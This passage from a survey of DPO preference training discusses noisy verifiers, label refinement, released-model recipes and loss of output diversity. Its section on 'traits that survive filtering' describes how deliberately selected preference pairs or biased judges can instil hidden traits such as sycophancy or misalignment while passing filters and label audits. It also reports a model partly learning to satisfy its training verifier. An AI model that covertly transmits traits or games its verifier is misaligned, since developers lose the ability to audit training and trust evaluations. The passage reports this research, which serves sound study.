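In long texts, a model can also avoid errors by making fewer claims. VERI-DPO, the method in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, guards against this when building its preference pairs, as described earlier. The researchers also rejected any training checkpoint whose summaries were more than 5% shorter than the original model's or contained more than 0.5 fewer claims on average.

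Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on preference pairs made by a verifier and tested on 120 prompts from 20 held-out patients. The share of claims that contradicted the patient's record fell from 10.7% to 1.9% when judged by the same verifier, and from 11.6% to 6.4% when judged by GPT-4o, which had no part in training. The summaries also became longer, and both judges found more supported claims in them, so the model did not reduce its errors by saying less.

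The two judges' error rates are not directly comparable because they checked claims against different selections of evidence, but the much larger relative fall under the training verifier suggests that the model partly learned to satisfy that verifier. Two medical-text researchers also compared pairs of summaries without knowing which model had written each one. In 100 assessments, they preferred VERI-DPO's summary for factual accuracy 56 times and the original model's 18 times. Neither was a practising clinician, and they agreed with each other only moderately.

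The researchers then froze every part of the method and ran it on records from 1,000 new patients. Contradicted claims fell from 1.94% to 0.93% when judged by the verifier used in training, but only from 11.17% to 10.22% when judged by GPT-4o. The number of claims per summary hardly changed. The improvement under GPT-4o is statistically clear but much smaller than in the first test, and 54.4% of the summaries still had at least one contradicted claim. Both sets of records come from the same hospital, so neither test shows how the method would work at other hospitals.

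To find out which guards mattered, the researchers built alternative sets of pairs from the same prompts and trained three models on each.

| Training pairs | Extra claims in chosen summary | Contradicted, training verifier | Contradicted, GPT-4o | Duplicated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All guards | +0.1 | 1.3% | 7.4% | 1.8% |
| No coverage or repetition guards | −1.6 | 1.6% | 8.6% | 9.0% |
| No limits on flagged claims | +0.4 | 2.0% | 7.1% | 0.8% |
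| Random pairs and order | −0.1 | 10.3% | 10.2% | 8.4% |

Removing the coverage and repetition guards increased the difference the verifier measured between chosen and rejected summaries. The pairs were better by that measure, but models trained on them repeated themselves more and made more errors according to GPT-4o. The training verifier's results differed little between the models, so evaluating with it alone would have missed most of the problem. The limits on how many claims the verifier could flag in a chosen summary had less effect, and GPT-4o's results give no clear reason to keep them.

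DPO on randomly ordered pairs of summaries left the error rate close to the original model's, so the benefit came from the verifier's preferences rather than from DPO itself. Those preferences helped even though most of the verifier's high-confidence warnings about individual claims were false alarms.

### Training on checked answers

When each prompt has a known answer, a program can check which responses are correct. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used the correct solutions to train a generator, and used pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to train a separate verifier with DPO. The verifier then chose among 64 solutions to each test problem. Over three rounds with Llama 2 and Code Llama models, test accuracy was 4 to 17 percentage points higher than with earlier methods of self-improvement and verification. A 7B model beat the untuned 70B Llama 2 on GSM8K, but it needed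 many attempts at each problem.

In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained the generator itself on the same kind of pairs, so that it needs only one attempt at each problem. They used about 8,000 problems from the MATH dataset and paired right with wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After six rounds, the model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had risen from 32.0% to 48.2%. Comparable models trained with reinforcement learning and checked answers scored between 43.7% and 48.7%.

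DPO also used much less compute. It took four A800 graphics processors about a day, or fewer than 100 processor-hours. One of the reinforcement-learning runs used 32 of the faster H100 processors for a day and a half, or more than 1,100 processor-hours. The accuracy comparison is less precise than it appears from the averages, because two of the five benchmarks are very small. On AIME24, which has 30 problems, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

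Accuracy had nearly stopped improving after three rounds, at 44.5%. Tu and colleagues then raised the sampling temperature to get more varied solutions, and accuracy reached 48.2% in the sixth round before dropping to 47.6% in the seventh. Without this change, the best result was 46.2%. Once a model's answers to a problem are all similar, even a perfect verifier can find few useful differences between them.

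Correct labels did not help every model. One round of training with checked answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's average across four mathematics tests from 56.7% to 63.0%, but Llama 3.1 8B's only from 25.4% to 25.7%. Tu and colleagues attribute this to behaviours that Qwen already showed, such as reconsidering a step, and Llama did not. Correct labels also did not reliably extend the range of problems a model could solve. For Qwen2.5-7B, the chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts changed by no more than 0.3 points on three of the tests and rose from 35.3% to 41.2% on the fourth. Self-checking is therefore not the only cause of the flat Pass@32 that Qi and colleagues found, since DPO on a model's own answers seems to have much the same effect when every label is right.

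Tu and colleagues also reversed some of the labels at random. Accuracy fell little at low reversal rates but sharply at higher ones. This result supports the earlier calculation that random errors weaken a preference long before they reverse it. The experiment doesn't cover a verifier that repeatedly makes the same mistake.

### Another use for unreliable comparisons

If comparisons are unreliable, DPO may not be the best way to use them. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studied a large model supervised only by a weaker source. In one experiment, a 2B model wrote example solutions to GSM8K problems, and a 7B model learned from them, including their mistakes. A second version of the 2B model then compared pairs of answers.

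In this setting, DPO with a low $\beta$ let the model move far from the reference policy, and the model learned the comparer's mistakes. A high $\beta$ kept it too close to the reference policy to unlearn the errors in the example solutions. This trade-off disappeared when an oracle made the comparisons, and a low $\beta$ then worked best.

The alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to repair the example solutions. Ye and colleagues split the examples into two halves and train a model on each. Each model then writes new solutions for the half it has not seen, so it is less likely to repeat memorised errors. The weak comparer chooses between the old and new solution for each problem. Each round changes at most 15% of the examples, starting with those where the comparer is most confident. Finally, they train a fresh copy of the original pretrained model on the repaired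 set using ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

| GSM8K accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

Ye and colleagues had already partly protected DPO from unreliable comparisons by giving it only the 15% with the highest confidence. When DPO used all the comparisons, accuracy after one round was 32%. Label refinement also did better than DPO on mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. It needed the comparisons, because performance fell when new solutions replaced old ones without being compared.

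A mistaken comparison probably does less harm in label refinement than in DPO. In label refinement, it leaves one bad example in a large set, and the next model starts afresh. In DPO, it pushes the model away from the better answer, and later rounds build on the result. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern with people who had only a minute or two for each task. Label refinement improved a 70B model over two rounds, while DPO levelled off.

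The evidence does not show that supervised fine-tuning is generally better than DPO when labels are noisy. In the VERI-DPO experiment, fine-tuning on the chosen summaries alone left 10.1% of claims contradicted, compared with 1.9% for DPO. In the MMMU experiment, DPO on gated pairs did slightly better than supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses. Ye and colleagues started from example solutions with specific flaws that their method could repair. A model that already answers better than its examples has less to gain from that method.

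### What each kind of checking adds and costs

Tu and colleagues directly compared using known answers with using a separate verifier's verdicts in one round of DPO with Qwen2.5-7B. The average score was 63.0% with known answers, 63.2% with verdicts from the 671B model DeepSeek-V3, and 62.8% with verdicts from a 7B reward model. The source of the verdicts therefore made little difference on standard mathematics problems. But the 7B reward model was trained on DeepSeek's labels after those that conflicted with the known answers had been removed, so its result doesn't show that a verifier can do as well when the answers are unknown.

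Self-checking needs no known answers and no second model, so a developer can run it on any collection of prompts. It takes computing time, and the experiment by Qi and colleagues used 128 written verdicts per puzzle. Developers still need some questions with known answers to evaluate the results, since voting at the usual threshold achieved 62% of the oracle's gain for Gemma 3 4B but lowered the accuracy of the 1B model. Better instructions can matter as much as a larger model. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy in checking 60 puzzle answers ranged from 70% to 92% depending on the verification prompt, and the prompt written specifically for the puzzles did worst.

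A separate verifier can supply knowledge that the learner lacks, such as what a patient's record says, but developers have to pay for a larger model or build a specialised one. VERI-DPO's verifier, for example, was trained on about 9,200 claims labelled by clinicians. Given the MMMU results, developers also need a new held-out test for each task, even if the verifier worked well on the last one.

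Checking responses against known answers takes almost no compute per response and avoids most false labels, but it works only for tasks with a definite answer and prompts whose answer someone has already found. It also doesn't check the reasoning, so a response that reaches the correct answer of 17:25 through two errors that cancel out would still pass.

Developers who have answers for only some prompts can combine the methods, and the order seems to matter. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B first on easy puzzles and then on harder ones, varying the source of the verdicts in each round. The table gives the best result where they tried several thresholds in the second round.

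| Verdicts on easy puzzles | Verdicts on harder puzzles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 44.8% |
| Oracle | Own | 48.0% |
| Own | Oracle | 53.3% |
| Oracle | Oracle | 53.3% |

When the oracle checked the harder puzzles, it made no difference whether the oracle or the model had checked the easy ones. At least on these puzzles, a developer could have let the model check its own work on the easy problems and used the known answers only for the harder ones.

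## Released and deployed models: data recipes and lost diversity

Developers who release models mix several kinds of preference pairs and combine DPO with other training. Their recipes show which labelling methods they rely on at full scale, and some publish enough checkpoints for others to measure how outputs changed at each stage.

### Olmo 3: pairs ordered by model size

*Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the models' training recipe in unusual detail. The models have 7 or 32 billion parameters and come in two main lines: Think models, which reason at length before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

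The Think line used 200,000 preference pairs. For each prompt, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth of the size, wrote the rejected one. No judge compared the responses, and no verifier checked the answers. This method, delta learning, assumes that the gap in quality between two responses matters more than the quality of either. The developers also chose it because a judge works best with responses from a varied pool of models, and few models with open reasoning traces were available.

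Always preferring the larger model's answer produces few reversals but many uninformative pairs. Suppose the large model answers 95% of questions correctly and the small one 60%, and their mistakes are independent. Then only 3% of the pairs rank a wrong answer above a right one, but 57% contain two right answers. From those pairs, DPO can only learn differences in how the two models write.

The developers filtered the chosen responses by topic and removed those that mentioned other model developers. They left the rejected responses unfiltered, because an incorrect response might provide a useful contrast. They also removed prompts that overlapped with their benchmarks.

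Further fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's responses alone made the 7B Think model worse. When the same kind of responses were used as the chosen half of DPO pairs, the model's average over ten benchmarks rose from 70.1 to 72.7, though its accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 77.9% to 75.9%. These figures come from a single evaluation run.

For the Instruct line, the developers used about 260,000 prompts and added pairs judged by GPT-4.1. Despite the newer judge and stronger models writing the responses, these pairs initially gave a development model an average score of 55.4, compared with 55.5 for the older OLMo 2 preference data. The developers suspected that the responses were all too good to differ usefully. Adding responses from weak models raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the lowest-scoring response raised it to 57.4. Judged pairs and size-ordered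 pairs improved different benchmarks, and a mixture worked better than either alone.

In both kinds of pair, the chosen response tended to be longer. It was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the size-ordered pairs. The developers therefore limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data. This lowered some mathematics scores, but they preferred the shorter answers when they tried the models by hand, and the 7B model did better after reinforcement learning. As they added more pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and a logic test peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs.

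The size-ordered pairs are off-policy because neither response comes from Olmo. This recipe avoids self-scoring but still relies on other models' outputs.

### Ministral 3: two samples and a soft label

*Ministral 3* (2026), from Mistral AI, describes a recipe closer to the loop in earlier sections. Throughout training, the current model writes two responses to each prompt, and a separate reward model estimates the probability $p$ that one is better than the other, so the pairs do not go out of date.

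The loss uses that probability instead of a hard label. It has the same form as conservative DPO, with a weight of $p$ on the first response being better and $1-p$ on the second being better, but each pair has its own $p$. A $p$ of 0.5 trains the model to treat the two responses as equal, while a $p$ of 0.95 trains it to strongly prefer the first. The approach only helps if the probabilities are reasonably accurate, so the developers also adjusted the reward model's temperature to calibrate them.

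A response that gets stuck in an infinite loop automatically loses, regardless of its reward model score. For the reasoning models, the developers remove the reasoning before the reward model scores a response, so a response with faulty reasoning can still win if its final text scores well. They report that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than either supervised fine-tuning or DPO on fixed pairs.

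### Walmart: one relevance model in four roles

Shoppers often search with different words from those in product descriptions. Walmart therefore has a small language model write likely search queries for each product, and adds any new words from those queries to the product's index entry. Li, Liu and colleagues trained this model with DPO and deployed it on Walmart.com (*Query Generation with Direct Preference Optimization for Document Expansion in E-commerce Search*, 2026).

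The labels came from a relevance model that Walmart had fine-tuned on human judgements. It labels a query's match to a product as exact, substitute or irrelevant. The query-writing model generated several queries per product, and the researchers paired an "exact" query, as the chosen response, with an "irrelevant" query, as the rejected one. They trained on 10 million such pairs.

The relevance model also filtered the data for supervised fine-tuning, and it removes weak queries before they enter the index. It scored the larger of the two test sets, which had 1.6 million products. If it wrongly accepted the query "dog waterer" for a pigeon's drinking bowl, none of these steps would catch the mistake.

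The main results are more credible because people judged the queries for a separate set of 1,000 products. DPO cut the share of irrelevant queries by 50%, and the filter brought the total reduction to 64%. A second round of labelling and DPO gave no clear further gain, which Li and colleagues attribute to overfitting. In a two-week test on the live site, DPO and the filter together raised the add-to-basket rate of search sessions by 0.36%. Sales value rose by 0.17%, which could be due to chance.

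The number of new words per product fell from 6.0 to 4.9, an 18% drop in the words the system is meant to supply, though the researchers call this relatively stable and conclude that diversity did not suffer. Some of the lost words were presumably wrong, but a count can't show how many were useful.

### What the recipes leave out

For these training stages, none of the three reports gives the chosen-response precision of its pairs, how often the labeller would change its label if it judged the same pair again, or how much results vary when the same training is repeated. The description of Ministral's reward model also omits who or what labelled that model's training pairs. There is partial evidence of label quality for Walmart, where 87% of the queries that passed the relevance filter at the chosen cutoff were exact matches. The same model labelled the DPO pairs, but it used a different rule,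 so the 87% figure does not directly apply to them.

Olmo 3's developers released the data and the intermediate checkpoints, which lets outsiders fill some of these gaps.

### Diversity across Olmo 3's checkpoints

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 of the 7B checkpoints on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, code and story writing. Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt at the same sampling settings, and the researchers removed any reasoning from the answers before comparing them.

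They used four measures of output diversity. The main one converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and averages the distance between pairs of vectors. The Vendi score uses the same vectors to estimate the effective number of different answers, so 16 identical answers score 1. The third counts distinct word sequences, and the fourth uses a classifier to estimate how much the answers contradict one another.

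The table shows the change in diversity of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity. The base model had no instruction or preference training.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think line lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning, which used reasoning traces from only two models. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model, and fine-tuning it on data from more sources restored about 40% of the lost diversity. DPO then removed much of that gain. However, DPO slightly increased diversity on three mathematics and code tasks in the Think line and on GSM8K in the Instruct line.

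The answers became more alike in meaning, even when their wording became more varied. For the Think model's stories, the word-sequence measure of diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who counted only distinct phrases would have concluded that diversity had improved.

Some of the lost diversity was a useful loss, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer different wrong answers. To allow for this, Karouzos and colleagues compared only the correct answers on six tasks. The share of the loss that remained was 83% on IFEval, 57% to 64% on the mathematics tasks, and less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The stories had no correct answer to compare, but an automated judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

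Lost diversity also makes repeated sampling less useful. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the Think model's by only 0.4, although the Think model already scored 93% with a single answer. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, taking the most common answer made every model less accurate because that answer was often the misconception.

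A model's outputs can become less diverse without reducing the number of problems it can solve. *Olmo 3* reports that DPO made the Think model's outputs less random but raised its chance of solving a competition mathematics problem at least once in up to 32 attempts. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, self-checking left the chance of success within 32 attempts (Pass@32) flat. One possible reason for the difference is that Olmo's chosen responses came from a larger model and could contain solutions that the 7B model would rarely find, whereas on-policy pairs contain only the model's own responses.

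### Why checkpoints cannot separate the loss from the data

The Instruct line lost 23 points at DPO, while the Think line lost 4. Both lines used DPO, so the method alone cannot explain the difference. The lines started from different models, and the Instruct pairs included GPT-judged responses and multi-turn conversations, with a limit on length differences. The checkpoints don't show which of these mattered, so the larger loss can't be attributed to the data alone.

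Karouzos and colleagues think the starting point mattered more than the preference pairs, because the Think model had little diversity left to lose. That can explain only part of the difference, since DPO removed about 37% of the Instruct model's remaining diversity but only about 11% of the Think model's. Karouzos and colleagues add that DPO's gradients are small when both responses are close to what the model would already write. However, Qwen models wrote the Think pairs, so the responses may not have been that close.

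The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of DPO. Isolating it would require training copies of one checkpoint on the same pairs with different losses, then repeating the test with different pairs. A line of Olmo models trained by reinforcement learning alone kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but it skipped supervised fine-tuning as well as DPO. Those models also solved only 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on one attempt, so their diversity came with a considerable loss of accuracy.

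### How a majority becomes near-certainty

DPO should in theory reduce diversity even with good labels. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) attributes this to the KL penalty that DPO inherits from RLHF.

Suppose 80% of people prefer response $y$ to response $y'$, and the reference policy gives the two equal probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward is $\log(0.8/0.2) = \log 4$. The best policy from the background section divides rewards by $\beta$ before exponentiating them, so

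$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\log 4}{\beta}\right) = 4^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ this is $4^{10}$, or about a million to one. The model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time, even though a fifth of people prefer the other answer. This resembles the earlier example in which each round of self-rewarding squared the model's probabilities, but here a single round raises the odds to the tenth power.

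The KL penalty combines two terms that pull in different ways. One is entropy, $H(\pi)$, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability more widely. The other is cross-entropy, $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is higher when the policy writes text that the reference policy finds unlikely. Soft Preference Learning, the remedy that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives each term its own weight:

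$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives the usual objective. Raising $\alpha$ rewards variety without strengthening the pull towards the reference policy. The table shows the best policy's share of majority answers when $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference policy is evenly split.

| Entropy weight $\alpha$ | 80% prefer the majority answer | 55% prefer the majority answer |
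|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (same as DPO) | 99.9999% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 60% |
| 1 | 80% | 55% |

The matching training loss needs only a small change to DPO:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

In theory, this has the same effect as raising the sampling temperature for whole responses. Ordinary temperature acts on each token separately, and a few unlikely tokens can turn a long response into nonsense. In Slocum and colleagues' tests on Mistral-7B models, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than DPO with a higher token temperature on all nine combinations of measures. It beat every sampling method they tested on six of the nine.

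Variety helped on the hardest GSM8K mathematics problems, where, with 128 attempts, the method did 10% better than ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO was best on easy and medium problems because concentrating on the most likely answer usually worked.

Real training runs may stop well short of this optimum. The theory also assumes that disagreement should be preserved, which is not always right. If a judge picks 17:25 over 17:15 in 80% of its verdicts, a model that answers 17:25 almost every time is an improvement. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that overweighting the majority can help remove noise, and suspect that this is why quality falls when $\alpha$ is large.

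If a model judge labels the data and always picks the same style, the labels split 100% to 0%, regardless of what people would have chosen. Soft Preference Learning can preserve disagreement that is present in the labels, but it can't restore views that are missing from them.

### Pairs that reward variety

DPO can also make outputs more varied if the pairs reward variety. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) built such pairs to help detect factual errors. Their detector samples several answers from a model to the same question and treats disagreement as a warning. This fails when the model repeats the same mistake. In a pilot test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its errors.

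In each preference pair, the chosen response is a list of answers with the same meaning but different wording, and the rejected response is a list of near-identical answers. Training with DPO at the usual $\beta$ of 0.1 made the model's outputs more diverse. The detector also improved. For Llama on the general-knowledge dataset TriviaQA, the chance that it gave a wrong answer a higher warning score than a right one rose from 0.78 to 0.82. But for Mistral on another dataset, that chance fell slightly, from 0.71 to 0.70.

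Each training response was a whole list, while most preference data contain one answer per response, so the method does not apply directly to ordinary pairs. The pairs also used known correct answers. Still, the result shows that the DPO loss does not always reduce diversity, since it reinforces whatever distinguishes chosen from rejected responses.

### When writing style gives away the label

The same property can cause problems for size-ordered pairs. If one model always writes the chosen response and another always writes the rejected one, a model trained with DPO can learn to imitate the first model's habits without learning to give better answers.

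Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a simple formula for this risk. Let $p_c$ be the share of the larger model's responses that have some stylistic feature, such as bold text, and $p_r$ the share for the smaller model. If the models write independently, someone who looks only at that feature can identify the chosen response with accuracy

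$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bold text in 70% of its responses and the smaller one in 20%, the accuracy is 75%. Collecting more pairs from the same two models will not reduce it. An average over the whole dataset can also hide the problem. If the larger model uses more bold text in mathematics and less in code, the two differences may cancel in the average, but a model trained on the data can still learn the separate pattern for each topic.

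To test this, Curci and colleagues took the prompts from an existing OLMo 2 preference dataset, had pairs of models write new responses, and always labelled the larger model's response as chosen. Training on the original data, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models, raised OLMo 2 1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the size-ordered pairs lowered it by 0.1 points. Across the models they trained with DPO, accuracy at ordering the pairs was about 27 percentage points higher for the size-ordered data than for the original data, but this did not produce better answers.

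Many of the labels could be predicted from response length. Qwen3 4B wrote longer responses than Qwen3 0.6B in 82% of pairs. One pair of OLMo 2 models had almost no length difference and still gave poor results, so the researchers looked at formatting in answers to GSM8K problems. They trained a simple classifier on features such as bold text and hash marks, but not length. Its score for separating chosen from rejected responses was 83% for that OLMo pair and 100% for another pair of models, where 50% is chance.

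They did not remove the style differences and retrain, so they have not shown directly that style caused the poor results. They tested this indirectly by drawing responses from nine models instead of two, still without a judge. Average gains rose for three of the four models they trained (from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma 2 2B) but remained well below those from judged data. The average gain for Mistral-7B did not improve.

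These results seem to conflict with Olmo 3's success using Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, a combination that Curci and colleagues also tested, but the conditions differed. The Olmo 3 Think models learned from long reasoning traces, and the Instruct recipe added judged pairs and limited length differences in chat. Curci and colleagues trained smaller or older models on responses without reasoning. Size-ordered pairs may work best when the gap in reasoning is large enough to outweigh the gap in style.

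On-policy pairs avoid this problem because one model writes both responses. The problem can return when a method always labels the revision as preferred over the original, as SGPO does. If the revision prompt tends to produce longer answers or more headings, those features predict the label even if the revision fixed nothing.

### Traits that survive filtering

Developers can look for formatting and length, but some traits pass from one model to another through text that seems unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the best-known experiments, by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes acquired the same obsession, even though a filter for mentions of cats would have found nothing to remove.

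Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. As its title indicates, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* links it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight of its new tasks, including news summaries, and presents a method to detect and prevent it. Those experiments also used LoRA, so they do not show whether the effect depends on it.

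Selecting from existing preference pairs can transmit a trait to a model without adding any new text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a technique by Aden-Ali and colleagues called logit-linear selection. A teacher model scores the pairs in a dataset according to how a prompt describing the trait shifts its outputs, and the researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs. These pairs look unrelated to the trait, but DPO on them still produces it. Unlike the original subliminal learning effect, this one also reaches student models that differ from the teacher. In one test, training on 25,000 pairs selected from 740,000 to transmit sycophancy or misaligned behaviour increased the targeted trait compared with training on a random selection.

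*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a model on selected pairs from public datasets such as Stack Exchange and measured how often it wrote stories about owls. The selection kept every pair's original label, so an audit for wrong labels would not have exposed it.

A push towards some trait that is too small for a reader to notice in one preference pair could still add up over a whole dataset. Suppose each selected pair pushes the model towards the trait by only 5% of the usual random variation between pairs. Over 25,000 independent pairs, the random variation mostly cancels out, and the average push is about eight times its standard error.

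Traits may also pass through the labels. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) tests a setup where a neutral student model writes every response and a judge with a hidden preference only chooses between them. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can pass through a judge's scores. In some of its runs, the judge is the student's own model with an added prompt, which is close to self-scoring.

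A verifier that checks for correct answers would not stop this, since both responses in a pair can be correct. It could contribute if it happened to favour pairs linked to a trait. But in these experiments, researchers deliberately prompted models or selected data to transmit a particular trait, so the results show that preference data can carry hidden traits, not that ordinary filtering often introduces them.

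### Self-training across several models

If a loop built on one model reinforces that model's habits, using several models might help. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this with groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small language models. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among the models in each group. After training, the models generated new text, which they pooled, shuffled and divided among the group's models for the next round. They repeated this for ten rounds and measured how well each model predicted real Wikipedia text.

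A single model did best at first because it saw all the data, but its predictions quickly got worse as it trained on its own output. Averaged over all ten rounds, the group of four performed best. The group of 16 started badly because each model had only a sixteenth of the data, but it improved over time. The best number of models rose with the number of rounds.

This pattern held when the researchers added 10% real text in each round. With larger models, the single-model loop got worse faster, so the advantage of using several models grew. But even the larger models had only 350 million parameters. They learned to predict text rather than to prefer one response to another, and no judge or verifier selected their training data.

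The closest evidence for preference training is the nine-model test by Curci and colleagues, which also found that mixing sources helped. Neither experiment ran several rounds of DPO with a group of models. The models in such a group would also need to make different mistakes from one another, for the same reason that a second verifier needs to make different mistakes from the first.
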